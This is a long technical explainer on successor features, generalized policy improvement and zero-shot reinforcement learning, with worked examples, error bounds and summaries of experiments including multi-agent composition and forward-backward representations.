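Suppose the new weights are a sum of old ones, each multiplied by a number that is not negative:

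w = α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + … + αₙwₙ

The value of any policy under w is then the same sum of its values under w₁, w₂ and so on. No policy can earn more under w₁ than the policy that is optimal for w₁, and the same is true of the other old weights. Writing Vᵢ for the best possible value under wᵢ, the best possible value under w is therefore at most

α₁V₁ + α₂V₂ + … + αₙVₙ

The agent already knows these values because it has learned an optimal policy for each old task. If w can be written as such a sum in several ways, the agent uses the one that gives the lowest limit. It then compares this limit with the value of its best stored policy and learns a new policy only if the gap exceeds a chosen percentage. Alegre and colleagues prove that this limit equals the number optimistic linear support uses to rank its corners.

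With all three policies in the x, y, z example, the limit is (1 × 0.9) + (10 × 0.9) + (2 × 0.9) = 11.7. The best stored policy earns 9, so a new policy could improve on it by at most 30 per cent. In fact, no new policy could earn more than 9, but the limit is still much tighter than Theorem 2, which allows a loss of 185. With only the two original policies, the agent cannot calculate a limit, because no sum of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) gives y any weight. This failure at least shows that no stored policy was trained for part of the new reward.

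Nemecek and Parr tested the rule in a grid with 12 basic tasks and 1,573 mixtures of them, presented in 10,000 different orders. When they let the agent accept a possible shortfall of up to about 20 per cent, it could skip much of the training, and the value of its best stored policy hardly fell. Most of the decline came when they allowed a larger shortfall. The predictions in this test were almost exact because the researchers calculated them from a complete description of the grid, but the rule also saved training in further tests with neural networks.

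### Planning a few steps before using the library

An agent can also avoid the error in the x, y, z example without learning another policy. In *Multi-Step Generalized Policy Improvement by Leveraging Approximate Models* (2023), Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues combine GPI with a short period of planning. The agent uses a model to simulate every plan for the next h steps. At the end of each plan, it uses its stored successor features to estimate what will follow. The value of a first action a is the highest value of any plan that starts with it:

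max over plans of E[ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γʰ⁻¹rₕ + γʰ × max over a′ and i of ψᵢ(sₕ, a′) · w ]

Here sₕ is the state after h steps. With h = 0 there is no planning, and the rule is ordinary GPI. As h grows, the rule approaches full model-based planning.

One step of planning is enough in the example. Using the model, the agent can work out that going left leads to L, where it predicts a value of 10 for y, so going left is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. With the one-step look-ahead that Cheng and colleagues recommend, the agent would still value going left at 0.9, because both stored policies take x at L.

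Ordinary GPI evaluates one free action followed by an old policy. Planning h steps ahead lets the agent evaluate h + 1 free actions before following an old policy. If ten more states lay between the start and L, the agent would have to plan 11 steps ahead to discover that going left was better. Short planning therefore helps most when the choice the old policies get wrong is only a few steps away.

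Planning makes errors in the stored predictions less important but introduces errors from the model. Suppose that the stored values are wrong by at most ε, the model's rewards by at most εr, and its probabilities for the next state by at most εp in total. Write vmax for the highest optimal action value. Alegre and colleagues prove that the agent then does at least as well as with exact planning and exact stored values, apart from a penalty of

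2/(1 − γ) × [ γʰε + (1 − γʰ)/(1 − γ) × (εr + γ × εp × vmax) ]

At γ = 0.9, planning ten steps ahead multiplies the error in the stored values by 0.35 and the model's error by 6.5. The best number of planning steps, h, therefore depends on whether the agent has learned the values or the model more accurately.

A second theorem limits how far the agent can be from optimal, but its term for the distance between old and new weights does not shrink as h grows. If the predictions and the model are exact, a tighter limit follows from the first theorem. Each step of exact planning multiplies the largest gap between the stored values and the optimal ones by at most γ, so h steps shrink the limit from Theorem 2 to γʰ times its size. In the x, y, z example, one step of planning lowers the limit from 202 to 182, although the actual loss is then zero.

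Alegre and colleagues compared the method with ordinary GPI and with a planner that ignored everything after its last simulated step. In a four-room environment where the agent sometimes moved at random, planning two steps ahead and then using the library did as well as planning 20 steps ahead without the library. When the researchers added random noise to the stored predictions, ordinary GPI failed badly, but an agent that planned far enough ahead did almost as well as without the noise.

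The researchers also trained a simulated robot arm to push a block to one of four places on a table, then tested it on tasks that rewarded it for being near some of the places and far from others. Planning up to five steps and then using the library beat planning 15 steps without it. Returns dipped slightly at intermediate numbers of planning steps (h), which the researchers attributed to errors in the model, but stayed above those of ordinary GPI.

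The model in these experiments predicted features instead of rewards, so the agent could keep using it when the weights changed. But the agent had to learn this model as well as its successor features, and plan again at every step. In the version for finite environments, the computation needed for planning grows with the number of states the agent could reach within h steps. Alegre and colleagues name this extra computation as the method's main limitation.

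## What happens when the new reward does not fit the features, or the world changes?

The errors in the previous section came from missing policies, and the agent could correct them by learning another policy or planning a few steps ahead. The method also assumes that the new reward is a weighted sum of the features the agent recorded, and that each action leads where it led when the agent learned its predictions. A larger library of policies does not fix the errors that arise when either assumption fails.

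### Rewards that no weights can express

Suppose the commuter has recorded only coffee and food as features and now starts to care about quiet. Two cafés both serve coffee and food, but one is next to a building site. Their features are identical, so φ · w is the same for both under every w. The commuter has to add a feature for quiet and learn its successor features from experience, which takes as long as learning a new set of cached values.

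A weighted sum of the features can also fail to express a reward that depends only on things the agent recorded. Suppose the commuter values coffee and food only together. Each item has a feature that is 1 if a stop provides it and 0 if it doesn't.

| Stop | φ (coffee, food) | Actual reward | Closest weighted sum, w = (1/3, 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Coffee only | (1, 0) | 0 | 1/3 |
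| Food only | (0, 1) | 0 | 1/3 |
| Both | (1, 1) | 1 | 2/3 |

For coffee alone to have a reward of 0, its weight must be 0, and the same goes for food. But then both together also have a reward of 0. The sizes of the errors in the last three rows always add up to at least 1, so the largest is at least 1/3. Setting both weights to 1/3 makes the largest error exactly 1/3.

An error of 1/3 is enough to make the agent choose the wrong route. Without discounting, a route past three coffee stands has successor features (3, 0) and an estimated value of 1. A route past one café that serves both has successor features (1, 1) and an estimated value of 2/3. The agent therefore takes the first route and earns 0, although the second would have earned 1.

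A third feature, equal to 1 when a stop provides both items, would solve the problem with weights (0, 0, 1), but the agent cannot work out predictions for this feature from those it has for the first two. Successor features of (0.5, 0.5) could describe either a café that serves both items on half of mornings, which is worth 0.5 to this commuter, or a café that serves only one of the items each morning, which is worth 0.

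### How much a poor fit can cost

In the paper with the 3D room, Barreto and colleagues extended their second theorem to rewards of any form. Let r be the true reward function, rᵢ a reward function the features can express, and rⱼ the reward function for which stored policy πⱼ is optimal. Write ‖r − rᵢ‖ for the largest difference between two reward functions on any step. If the agent uses GPI with the weights for rᵢ, then

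Q*(s, a) − Qπ(s, a) ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × ( ‖r − rᵢ‖ + min over j of ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖ + ε )

The last two terms come from the earlier theorem and account for the distance to the nearest stored task and the errors in the predictions. The new term, ‖r − rᵢ‖, is the distance between the true reward and the reward the agent uses instead. Its factor of 2/(1 − γ) arises as before, because replacing r with rᵢ can make the best policy look worse and the agent's policy look better.

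With the closest weights for the commuter and γ = 0.9, the new term allows a loss of up to 20 × 1/3 ≈ 6.7. The most any policy could earn, with a complete breakfast at every step, is 10. More policies or more accurate predictions would not reduce this term. It shrinks steadily as the fit improves, so Barreto and colleagues expect performance to decline gradually as the fit worsens. The loss was generally small in their 3D room test, where some tasks had no exact weights, which is consistent with this expectation.

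### Counting combinations instead of adding up features

In *Successor Feature Representations*, Chris Reinke and Xavier Alameda-Pineda remove the need for a weighted sum. Their agent predicts how often each possible value of the whole feature list will occur. For an action a in state s, the quantity ξ (xi) is the expected discounted number of steps on which the features equal φ:

ξπ(s, a, φ) = sum over k of γᵏ × probability that the features k steps later equal φ

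If R(φ) is the reward for a step with features φ, the action value is

Qπ(s, a) = sum over all φ of R(φ) × ξπ(s, a, φ)

The reward R can be any function of the features. For the café that serves both items on half of mornings, ξ is 0.5 for (1, 1) and 0.5 for (0, 0). For the café that alternates between the items, it is 0.5 for (1, 0) and 0.5 for (0, 1). With a reward of 1 for (1, 1) only, the agent correctly values the first café at 0.5 and the second at 0. It learns ξ with the usual temporal-difference rule, adding 1 for the combination it has just observed and 0 for the rest.

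When the features take a limited number of values, this is the same as giving ordinary successor features one yes-or-no feature for each combination. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, and twenty have over a million. For features that vary continuously, Reinke and Alameda-Pineda divided each one into 11 ranges. Three such features have 11³ = 1,331 combinations, so they predicted each feature separately, which needs only 33 numbers. Predicting features separately works only if the reward is a sum of one part for each feature, and the commuter's reward for breakfast is not. Counting combinations also doesn't help with quiet, because it was never recorded.

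Reinke and Alameda-Pineda tested the method in a version of the four-room environment where each object was orange or blue and a box or a triangle. In one set of 300 tasks, the reward was a weighted sum of these properties. In another, each combination had its own random reward, so an orange box could be good even if orange triangles and blue boxes were bad. Their agent earned more than one using ordinary successor features in both sets. The two agents did about equally well when a weighted sum fitted the rewards almost perfectly, but where the fit was worst, the agent using ordinary successor features earned less than half as much as theirs.

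In a second test, the agent drove a simulated car, and its features were the distances to three markers. Each task rewarded the car for keeping to certain preferred distances. A weighted sum of the features can reward the car for being near a marker or far from it, but not for keeping to a distance in between. Ordinary successor features did worse than Q-learning, which reused nothing from earlier tasks. The method that counts combinations did best, but only when the researchers supplied the reward function. When the agent had to estimate that function, it did so with a weighted sum, and this method also did worse than Q-learning.

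### Learning the features from data

If nobody knows in advance which features will matter, the agent can learn them by predicting the rewards of its training tasks, as the four-room and 3D agents did. The 3D agent used these predicted rewards as its features. Barreto and colleagues show that rewards used this way can express the same tasks as the underlying features if the training tasks are varied enough. Suppose one task gives a reward of 1 for coffee and 1 for food, and another gives 1 for coffee and −1 for food. Half the sum of the two rewards is the amount of coffee, and half their difference is the amount of food. Any weighted sum of coffee and food is therefore a weighted sum of the two rewards. In general, the agent needs as many independent training tasks as there are underlying features.

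It may seem simpler to learn φ and ψ together, by reducing the error in the learning rule for ψ. That error is

φ + γψ(s′, π(s′)) − ψ(s, a)

If the network is free to change φ, it can reduce the error to zero without learning anything. At γ = 0.9, for example, it can set every feature to 1 on every step and every prediction to 10, because 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0. Setting every feature and prediction to 0 also gives zero error. In both cases, all actions have the same successor features, so the agent can't use them to choose between actions, whatever the weights. Researchers call this representation collapse. Nikulski and colleagues avoided it by fixing their features in advance. They cite *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way*, a 2024 paper by Raymond Chua and colleagues, as one that counters it.

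Training the features to predict rewards helps prevent collapse, because a constant feature predicts the same reward on every step. The four-room agent also avoided collapse because it learned its features before it learned ψ. But training on rewards preserves only what some task has rewarded. If no training task depends on quiet, the network can leave quiet out without predicting rewards any worse, and an agent given a later task that depends on it is in the same position as the commuter.

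If the agent keeps adjusting its features as new tasks arrive, its older successor features become unusable, as Reinke and Alameda-Pineda point out. Suppose the first feature used to measure coffee and now measures food. A stored prediction of 0.81 for that feature still refers to coffee, but the agent will multiply it by the weight for food. The agent could convert its old predictions if each new feature were a known weighted sum of the old ones, but it has no such formula when a network has learned to detect something new.

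Counting combinations also lost its advantage when the features were learned. The two methods then did about equally well in the four-room test, and both did worse than Q-learning in the driving test. The clearest gains from non-linear rewards therefore depend on a designer who knows which features to measure.

### When actions lead somewhere new

Successor features can also become outdated while the rewards stay the same. In the earlier chain from A to B to C, suppose the agent gets a reward of 10 for stepping out of C, or can end the episode at A for a reward of 5. The passage from B to C then closes, so continuing from B ends the episode with no reward. The agent learns this on several walks that start from B.

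| Action | Stored ψ for stepping out of C | After walks from B | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go on from A | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Go on from B | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Step out of C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At A, the agent still values going on at 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, so it turns down the 5 and earns nothing. The caching agent made the same mistake for the same reason when the reward at C changed. New weights cannot help, because stepping out of C is still worth 10 to an agent that gets there. A planning agent would change one entry in its model, find that going on from A is worth 0, and take the 5. Researchers call this kind of test transition revaluation.

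The agent can detect a change in the world from errors in its feature predictions, but those errors don't show which of its predictions for distant states are now wrong.

### Starting from the old predictions

When its environment changes, an agent can use its old predictions as a rough guide instead of starting again. *A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments* (Abdolshah, Le and colleagues, 2021) treats each old successor feature as a noisy measurement of the new one. It combines old and new measurements with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates a value from known values at similar points and gives the uncertainty of the estimate.

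The more the environment may have changed, the more noise the method assigns to old measurements. In the maze and pole-balancing tests below, Abdolshah and colleagues gave new measurements a variance of 0.01 and old ones 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11, so a new measurement counted 11 times as much as an old one. If the old prediction for going on from A is 0.81 and a single new measurement there gives 0, the combined estimate falls to about 0.07. The estimates for similar states and actions fall too. This speeds up learning if similar states have similar futures, but two squares on either side of a new wall may have different ones.

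An earlier method assumed that the new successor features are a linear function of the old ones. This can fail, as it does in the chain. The old predictions for the C feature were 0.81 for going on from A and 1 for stepping out of C. The correct values are now 0 and 1, and no single multiplier turns 0.81 into 0 while leaving 1 unchanged.

Abdolshah and colleagues compared their method with this linear one and with ordinary successor features that kept learning. Each agent had 1,000 steps to adapt to the new environment before the researchers measured its rewards with learning switched off. Their method did best in all three tests. The most convincing test was balancing a pole on a moving cart, because lengthening the pole from 0.5 to 3 metres changes how it responds to every push. Another test used mazes with obstacles in new places, but the agent could walk through an obstacle for a penalty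 of 50, so moving the obstacles mainly changed the rewards. For the third, they took the grid with two types of object and added random movements and a square that ended the episode with a penalty.

The bound on the loss includes a term for the difference between the old and new transition probabilities, and this term is zero if they are the same. The method still needs experience of the new environment, so it shortens relearning but does not eliminate it.

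### Robust successor features

Nikulski and colleagues try to adapt to some changes in the environment as quickly as to changes in reward. They assume that the probability of each next state is a weighted sum of known transition features, just as reward is a weighted sum of reward features. On a slippery floor, for example, a move might succeed 95 per cent of the time in one known condition and 65 per cent in another, so an equal mixture gives 80 per cent. These transition weights, p, describe the current environment, as w describes the current reward.

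The agent stores a table τ (tau) for each state and action, with one row for each transition feature and one column for each reward feature. The value of an action is

Q(s, a) = p · τ(s, a) · w

so the agent can change p, w or both without relearning τ. However, when the agent applies a new p to a table learned under an old mixture, only the first step follows the new probabilities. All later steps still follow the old ones.

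Suppose an agent needs two successful moves to reach a coffee, and a slip on either one ends the episode. If each move used to succeed with probability 0.8, the old prediction, ignoring discounting, is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 coffees. If the probability falls to 0.5, the correct prediction is 0.25. Changing p corrects only the first move, giving 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. In their method, a neural network also takes the mixture for the later steps as an input, so the agent can request predictions that use the new mixture at every step. These predictions are correct only if the network generalizes well to a mixture it may never have trained on.

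The theorem of Nikulski and colleagues has separate terms for these errors. One depends on the stored task most like the new one. Another depends on the stored task whose transitions differ most from the present ones, because GPI may pick a value from any entry in the library. The second term grows very quickly with the discount factor γ. If each step's reward is between -1 and 1 and γ is 0.9, it allows a loss of 1,800 times the difference in transition probabilities. A difference of 0.01 therefore allows a loss of 18, although the values of any two policies can differ by at most 20. The bound shows which mismatches matter, but it guarantees almost nothing in practice.

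The researchers tested the method on a grid of three rows and four columns, with one square blocked, one exit giving a reward of 1 and another giving −1. They trained the agent on four combinations of slipperiness and penalty per step, then tested it on 620 combinations, giving it the correct p and w each time.

| Method | Share of states with the best action | Average error in action values |
|---|---|---|
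| Robust successor features | 93.6% | 0.063 |
| Same method, trained with varied slipperiness only | 91.3% | 0.263 |
| Same method, trained with varied step costs only | 86.8% | 0.186 |
| Universal successor features, with no input for transitions | 86.7% | 0.131 |

The universal successor features in the last row come from a single network that covers many policies. It trained on the same four environments without information about the floor, so it learned a compromise. Its errors were smallest when moves succeeded slightly less than 80 per cent of the time, close to the average of its training conditions. Robust successor features avoided that compromise, but the gap of about 7 percentage points amounts to less than one square on average in such a small grid. In a further test, where the agents had to estimate p and w, robust successor features adapted within 50 steps in every new environment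 tested, while universal ones did so only in some.

The method therefore handles changes in the strength of known influences, such as friction or wind. It does not help with a new passage or a blocked door unless the transition features already include that possibility. Its rewards must still be weighted sums of known features.

### When teammates also switch policies

An agent's environment includes other agents, so it can change when their behaviour does. In *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?*, published in August 2026, Zijian Zhao and Sen Li examine teams in which each agent applies GPI separately to its own library of policies. Each agent then makes its predictions as if its teammates still behaved as they did in a stored policy.

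Their counterexample has two agents and two stages. At each stage, each agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives a reward that depends on its choice and the room it is in. The agents go to room S if their first choices match and to room D if they differ. The table gives the rewards under the new weights.

| Stage | Agent 1 chooses 0 | Agent 1 chooses 1 | Agent 2 chooses 0 | Agent 2 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
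| Start | 33 | 48 | 56 | 94 |
| Room S | 36 | 60 | 119 | 84 |
| Room D | 101 | 27 | 59 | 34 |

The better of the two stored team policies earns 33 + 94 + 101 + 59 = 287, and the other earns 213. In the better policy, agent 1 first chooses 0 and agent 2 chooses 1, which takes them to room D. Both then choose 0, as they would in any room.

Now each agent applies GPI by itself. Agent 1 expects its partner to choose 1, so it values choosing 0 at 33 + 101 = 134 and choosing 1 at 48 + 36 = 84, and it chooses 0. Agent 2 expects agent 1 to choose 0, so it values choosing 0 at 56 + 119 = 175 and choosing 1 at 94 + 59 = 153, and it also chooses 0. They end up in room S, where agent 1 chooses 1 and agent 2 chooses 0, and the team earns 33 + 56 + 60 + 119 = 268.

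This is 19 less than the better stored policy earns, so the guarantee fails. The result of 268 is still higher than the other stored policy's 213, although Zhao and Li describe it as worse than every policy in the library. A central controller that applied GPI to both agents' actions together would earn 321, the maximum possible, because its predictions cover the whole team.

Zhao and Li attribute the loss to agent 1's outdated prediction, since agent 1 expected 134 and received 93. But correcting that prediction would have lowered the team's total even further. If agent 1 had known that agent 2 would choose 0, its best first choice would have been 1, and the team would have gone to room D and earned 48 + 56 + 101 + 59 = 264. Agent 2's prediction was accurate, but its choice raised its own reward by 22 and lowered its partner's by 41. The loss therefore also depends on each agent counting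 only its own reward.

One alternative is for the whole team to switch together between stored team policies. Zhao and Li prove that this never does worse than the best stored team policy, but it cannot serve a team whose members have new and different goals. They therefore trained another network to choose a stored policy for each agent, using predictions that account for the teammates' goals. They compared these methods on a 5 by 5 grid where two agents sought the same resources, and varied the chance that agents heading for the same square would collide.

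| Chance of collision | Each agent chooses alone | Team switches together | Central GPI | Trained selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 32.6 | 38.4 |
| 0.5 | 21.0 | 31.3 | 30.7 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 7.1 | 31.2 | 28.6 | 31.2 |

The fall from 38.8 to 7.1 is weaker support for the theory than it looks, because the features left out the penalty for collisions. The experiment therefore combines changing teammates with a reward that doesn't fit the features. Another result suggests that the missing penalty caused most of the fall. When the researchers added a team policy that sent both agents to the contested area, the team that switched together also fell to 7.1, although its library still contained a policy that scored 31.2. Its agents were not caught out by changes in each other's behaviour, but the values they used ignored collisions.

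In a simulation of 196 traffic signals, the choice between the two simple rules made little difference. With one goal for the whole city, signals choosing alone scored 2,009 and signals switching together scored 1,993. With different goals at each junction, the scores were 1,515 and 1,527. Losing the guarantee therefore caused no large loss in this more realistic test, but coordination still helped, as the trained selector scored about 8 per cent more than the better simple rule in both cases.

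### Which changes each design can follow

The table compares the three designs just after the agent has discovered a change at the place where it happened, before it has relearned its stored values or predictions. The planning agent is assumed to have a correct model and enough time to search it.

| Change | Cached action values | Successor features with GPI | Full planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature weights change, and the library contains the right later choices | No | Yes | Yes |
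| Feature weights change, and the library lacks a later choice that is now best | No | Partly: at least as good as the best stored policy | Yes |
| Reward depends on a combination of recorded features | No | Approximately, or exactly for stored policies if the agent counts combinations | Yes |
| Reward depends on something never recorded | No | No | Only if the model's states include it |
| An action leads somewhere new | No | No, except partly for mixtures of known transitions | Yes, once the agent corrects its model |
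| Teammates switch policies | No | No guarantee if each agent chooses alone | Only if the model predicts the teammates' new behaviour |

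## Can one learned model supply a policy for any reward?

An agent with a policy library chooses among policies it has trained and stores separate successor features for each. A single neural network could instead cover a range of policies, including policies for rewards it has never trained on. This is the aim of zero-shot reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a new reward function after training and has to act well on it without further learning or planning.

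### One network for many policies

In *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (2019), Diana Borsa, André Barreto and colleagues gave the network an extra input, a policy code z. The code is a list of numbers that selects one policy, πz, and the network's output ψ(s, a, z) gives the successor features of that policy. The codes are themselves reward weights, and πz is the policy that does best under them:

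πz(s) = argmax over a of ψ(s, a, z) · z

During training, the agent draws codes at random and applies the usual learning rule for ψ to each. When given new reward weights w, the agent sets z to w and takes the action with the highest value.

This could prevent the mistake in the earlier example, where the agent turned right for a reward of 2 because neither of its two policies would have taken the action worth 10 on the left. Training on many random codes would include some that put a high weight on that action. The network would still have to estimate the predictions for the exact weights (1, 10, 2) from those for similar codes, and this can go wrong because the best policy sometimes changes abruptly as the weights change. When the weight of y rises past the weight of x, the correct successor features for going left jump from (0.9, 0, 0) to (0, 0.9, 0), and a network that smooths over the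 jump gives predictions that match neither policy.

The agent can guard against such errors by applying GPI to several codes z₁ to zₙ at once:

π(s) = argmax over a of max over i of ψ(s, a, zᵢ) · w

If the network were exact, the code w would be enough, since its policy is optimal. The other codes help when the network predicts poorly for w but well for codes it has trained on. They also give the agent more chances to act on an overestimate, as a larger library does.

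The network still predicts only the features that someone chose or that an earlier stage of training produced. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues call this "the curse of φ" in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The features limit which rewards the agent can express, and those learned separately may also be hard to predict far ahead.

### Predicting visits to states instead of features

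Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier avoided choosing features in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021). Their method, forward-backward representations (FB), predicts future visits to states, as the successor representation does. A full table of visits would be far too large, so two networks produce it between them. The forward network F takes a state, an action and a code, and the backward network B takes a possible future state. Each outputs a list of d numbers. If ρ(s′) is the share of the training data in state s′, then

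expected discounted visits to s′ = F(s, a, z) · B(s′) × ρ(s′)

Weighting these visits by the rewards gives the action value under a reward function r:

Q(s, a) = sum over s′ of F(s, a, z) · B(s′) × ρ(s′) × r(s′)

= F(s, a, z) · [ sum over s′ of ρ(s′) × r(s′) × B(s′) ]

The second line takes F outside the sum because it doesn't depend on s′. The expression in brackets is the average of r(s′)B(s′) over the data. The agent can compute this average from a sample of states and their rewards. It then uses the result, zr, both as the policy code and as the weights:

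π(s) = argmax over a of F(s, a, zr) · zr

If the factorization is exact for every code, this policy is optimal for r. The product F(s, a, zr) · zr is then the true action value of the policy with code zr, and that policy takes the action with the highest value in every state. Policy improvement therefore cannot improve it, so it is optimal.

An exact factorization always exists when the number of states is finite and d equals that number. B(s′) can have 1/ρ(s′) in the position for s′ and zeros elsewhere. The code zr is then the list of rewards for all the states, and F gives the expected visits under the best policy for that list. The difficulty is then in learning F, which would have to contain the solution to every possible task in the environment.

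The agent trains both networks on recorded steps without rewards. It picks a code and a random state s′, then adjusts the networks so that the predicted visits to s′ equal the current visit, if there is one, plus γ times the visits predicted from the next state. Many pairs of networks give the same product. For example, doubling F and halving B leaves it unchanged. Touati and Ollivier therefore push the outputs of B towards a fixed size and towards being uncorrelated with each other. This also rules out the collapse described in the previous section, because a B that is the same in every state cannot have uncorrelated outputs.

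### What a short code leaves out

In practice d is much smaller than the number of states, so many reward functions share a code. Suppose an environment has two rooms of two squares each, the data cover all four squares equally, and B is (1, 0) in the first room and (0, 1) in the second.

| Reward function | Code zr | Reward the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 on one square of room 1 | (0.25, 0) | 0.5 on both squares of room 1 |
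| 0.5 on both squares of room 1 | (0.25, 0) | 0.5 on both squares of room 1 |
| 1 on one square of room 1, −1 on the other | (0, 0) | 0 everywhere |

In the first case, the agent finds the right room but has no reason to prefer the right square. In the last case, it cannot tell that the room matters. A short code hurts the agent most when the reward differs between states that B represents alike.

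The last column comes from a least-squares fit, which FB carries out implicitly. In *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) explain how FB corresponds to ordinary successor features. Let C be the matrix of average products of B's outputs, and define features φ(s) = C⁻¹B(s). F then gives the successor features of φ. The average of φφᵀ is C⁻¹CC⁻¹ = C⁻¹, so the least-squares weights are

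(C⁻¹)⁻¹ × average of r(s)φ(s) = C × C⁻¹ × average of r(s)B(s) = average of r(s)B(s)

This is the FB code. In the example, C has 0.5 on its diagonal and φ is (2, 0) in room 1, so the fitted reward there is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. FB therefore has the same span problem as other successor features, except that training determines the span.

The two calculations agree only if the states with known rewards are distributed like the training data. Suppose every square in room 1 has a reward of 1 and every square in room 2 has a reward of 2. The correct code is (0.5, 1). If three quarters of the sampled states come from room 1, averaging gives (0.75, 0.5), and an agent that could enter either room equally easily would choose room 1, which has the lower reward. Least squares on φ still gives (0.5, 1), because it corrects for how often each feature appears in the sample.

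### Sorting the methods

Di Ventura's group sorts zero-shot methods by what the model predicts and by whether training uses rewards. Some models predict action values directly. HILP, for example, places states in a space where distance represents travel time and learns a policy for moving in each direction. Given a new reward, HILP finds the direction that best fits that reward. Other models predict features or state visits, for example, and the agent computes action values from those predictions.

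| Method | What the model predicts | Rewards used in training | Finding a policy for a new reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library with GPI | Features, separately for each policy | None needed for a given policy | Compare all stored policies |
| Universal successor features | Features, for any code | Randomly drawn weights | Use the new weights as the code |
| Forward-backward | Visits to states, for any code | Randomly drawn codes | Average r(s)B(s) |
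| HILP | Action values, for any direction | Randomly drawn directions | Fit a direction to the reward |
| Proto successor measures | Visits, as a mixture of shared parts | None | Search for the best valid mixture |
| One-step FB | Visits under the policy that collected the data | None | Improve that policy once |

Di Ventura and colleagues propose a strict standard for zero-shot methods, under which the work an agent does after receiving the reward must not grow with the number of policies the model covers. Universal successor features and FB meet this standard if they use one code. A library of policies with GPI doesn't, although comparing ten stored policies takes little time. One-step FB also meets the standard, but it may not find the optimal policy because it improves an old policy only once.

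They also divide an agent's shortfall into three kinds of error. Reward error arises when no code expresses the reward exactly. Inference error arises when the method for finding a policy misses the best one, for example because the library doesn't contain it. Approximation error is the gap between the model's predictions and the correct values. A universal network removes the library's inference error because it can supply a policy for every code, but it has to predict correctly for all of them.

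To measure this trade-off, they computed all three errors exactly in a four-room grid with 104 squares. The features recorded which block of squares the agent was in. As the blocks got smaller, the reward error fell to zero, but the other errors grew because a library of fixed size had more possible tasks to cover and the universal successor features had more to predict. FB had no separate reward error. As d rose, its inference error fell but its approximation error grew. All three methods had similar total errors. The experiment used simple function models instead of neural networks, so a large network might balance these errors better.

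Training features and predictions together is one way to reduce the mismatch between them. TD-JEPA, a 2026 method by Marco Bagatella and colleagues, uses a single loss in which the features appear in both the predictor's input and its target. This encourages features whose future values the network can predict. The loss alone does not prevent collapse, so training needs another way to prevent it.

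### Which codes should the agent train on?

Most of these methods draw their training codes uniformly from all directions. Bendib's group argues that this wastes training as d grows, because an agent's body and surroundings let it vary its behaviour in only a few of those directions.

If ψπ is the total of discounted features that policy π collects from the start, its return under code z is ψπ · z. For a random code of length 1, the squares of its d entries add up to 1, so each averages 1/d. The variance of returns across policies is then, on average,

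(total variance of ψπ) / d

Suppose policies differ only in how far they walk, and that this distance has a variance of 1. The standard deviation of their returns is typically about 0.14 when d is 50 and 0.03 when d is 1,000. Multiplying all rewards by a constant would restore these differences, but it would also magnify the network's errors in the other 999 directions, where the policies don't differ.

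Bendib and colleagues therefore derive their codes from recorded behaviour. They sample random stretches of the recordings, add up the discounted features along each stretch, and scale the result to length 1. They then fit a probability distribution to these codes and draw the training codes from it, leaving the rest of the method unchanged.

They tested this on ExORL, a benchmark of recordings from simulated bodies that explored without a task. The agents controlled a two-legged walker, a cheetah and a four-legged robot, and had to stand, walk, run, jump or flip. For each test reward, the agent received the rewards of 5,120 random states and computed its code from them. The new codes improved scores by 20 per cent on average and beat uniform codes in 13 of 15 comparisons, with about equal results in the other two. At 750 and 1,000 dimensions, agents with uniform codes almost failed the cheetah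 and walker tasks, while performance stayed fairly stable with the new codes. Mixing uniform codes back in generally made the agents worse.

The test rewards suit this method because they are given for movements that are likely to appear in recordings of an active body. The researchers acknowledge that feasible but rarely recorded behaviour may get too few training codes. The new codes also cannot help with rewards outside the span of the features.

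*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025), by Andrea Tirinzoni and colleagues, extended FB to a simulated human body. Their model, Meta Motivo, learns while acting in the simulator, and its training favours policies that resemble a set of recorded movements. This steers the model away from the many useless ways the body could move, but may make it perform worse on rewards that call for unusual movements.

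### When the data do not show what an action does

An agent that learns only from recordings cannot try an action to check its predictions. FB uses the action with the highest predicted value in the next state, but the recordings may not include that action in that state. If the predicted value is too high, nothing in the data corrects it, and the error spreads back to earlier states.

*Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues, 2025) found clear signs of this in trained FB models. A considerable share of the predicted state-visit counts were negative, which is impossible, and others were enormous. Enlarging the original network design did not improve performance. An earlier remedy, which lowers the values of actions missing from the data, moved the predictions closer to a plausible range but left substantial errors.

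The BREEZE method learns the value of the next state only from recorded actions. It penalizes an estimate that is too low 99 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. If two actions appear equally often in a state and are worth 0 and 10, an ordinary average gives 5, but this penalty gives 9.9. The agent thus gets close to the value of the best recorded action without considering unrecorded ones. It learns to choose actions by imitating the recorded ones, with more weight on those that suit the current code. BREEZE also uses different network designs for F, B and the policy.

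The table gives scores on one of the four sets of recordings they used, averaged over the tasks for each body. They trained the agents once on all the data and once on a random sample of 100,000 steps.

| Body | FB, all data | HILP, all data | BREEZE, all data | FB, sample | BREEZE, sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 661 | 665 | 693 | 264 | 525 |
| Four-legged robot | 671 | 674 | 725 | 176 | 474 |
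| Robot arm | 32 | 52 | 84 | 7 | 36 |

With all the data, BREEZE beat FB in all 12 combinations of body and recordings, and HILP beat BREEZE in three. BREEZE's largest relative gains were on the arm, which had to reach particular places. With the smaller sample, BREEZE beat the FB methods in 11 of 12 combinations. On the walker in the table, using the smaller sample cut FB's score by 60 per cent and BREEZE's by 24 per cent.

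The scores with all the data are the best each method reached at any point in training. Zheng and colleagues had to choose that point by testing the agents on the rewards that were meant to be new to them. In practice, training would have to stop without these test results, and the agent might do worse.

### Images and distant rewards

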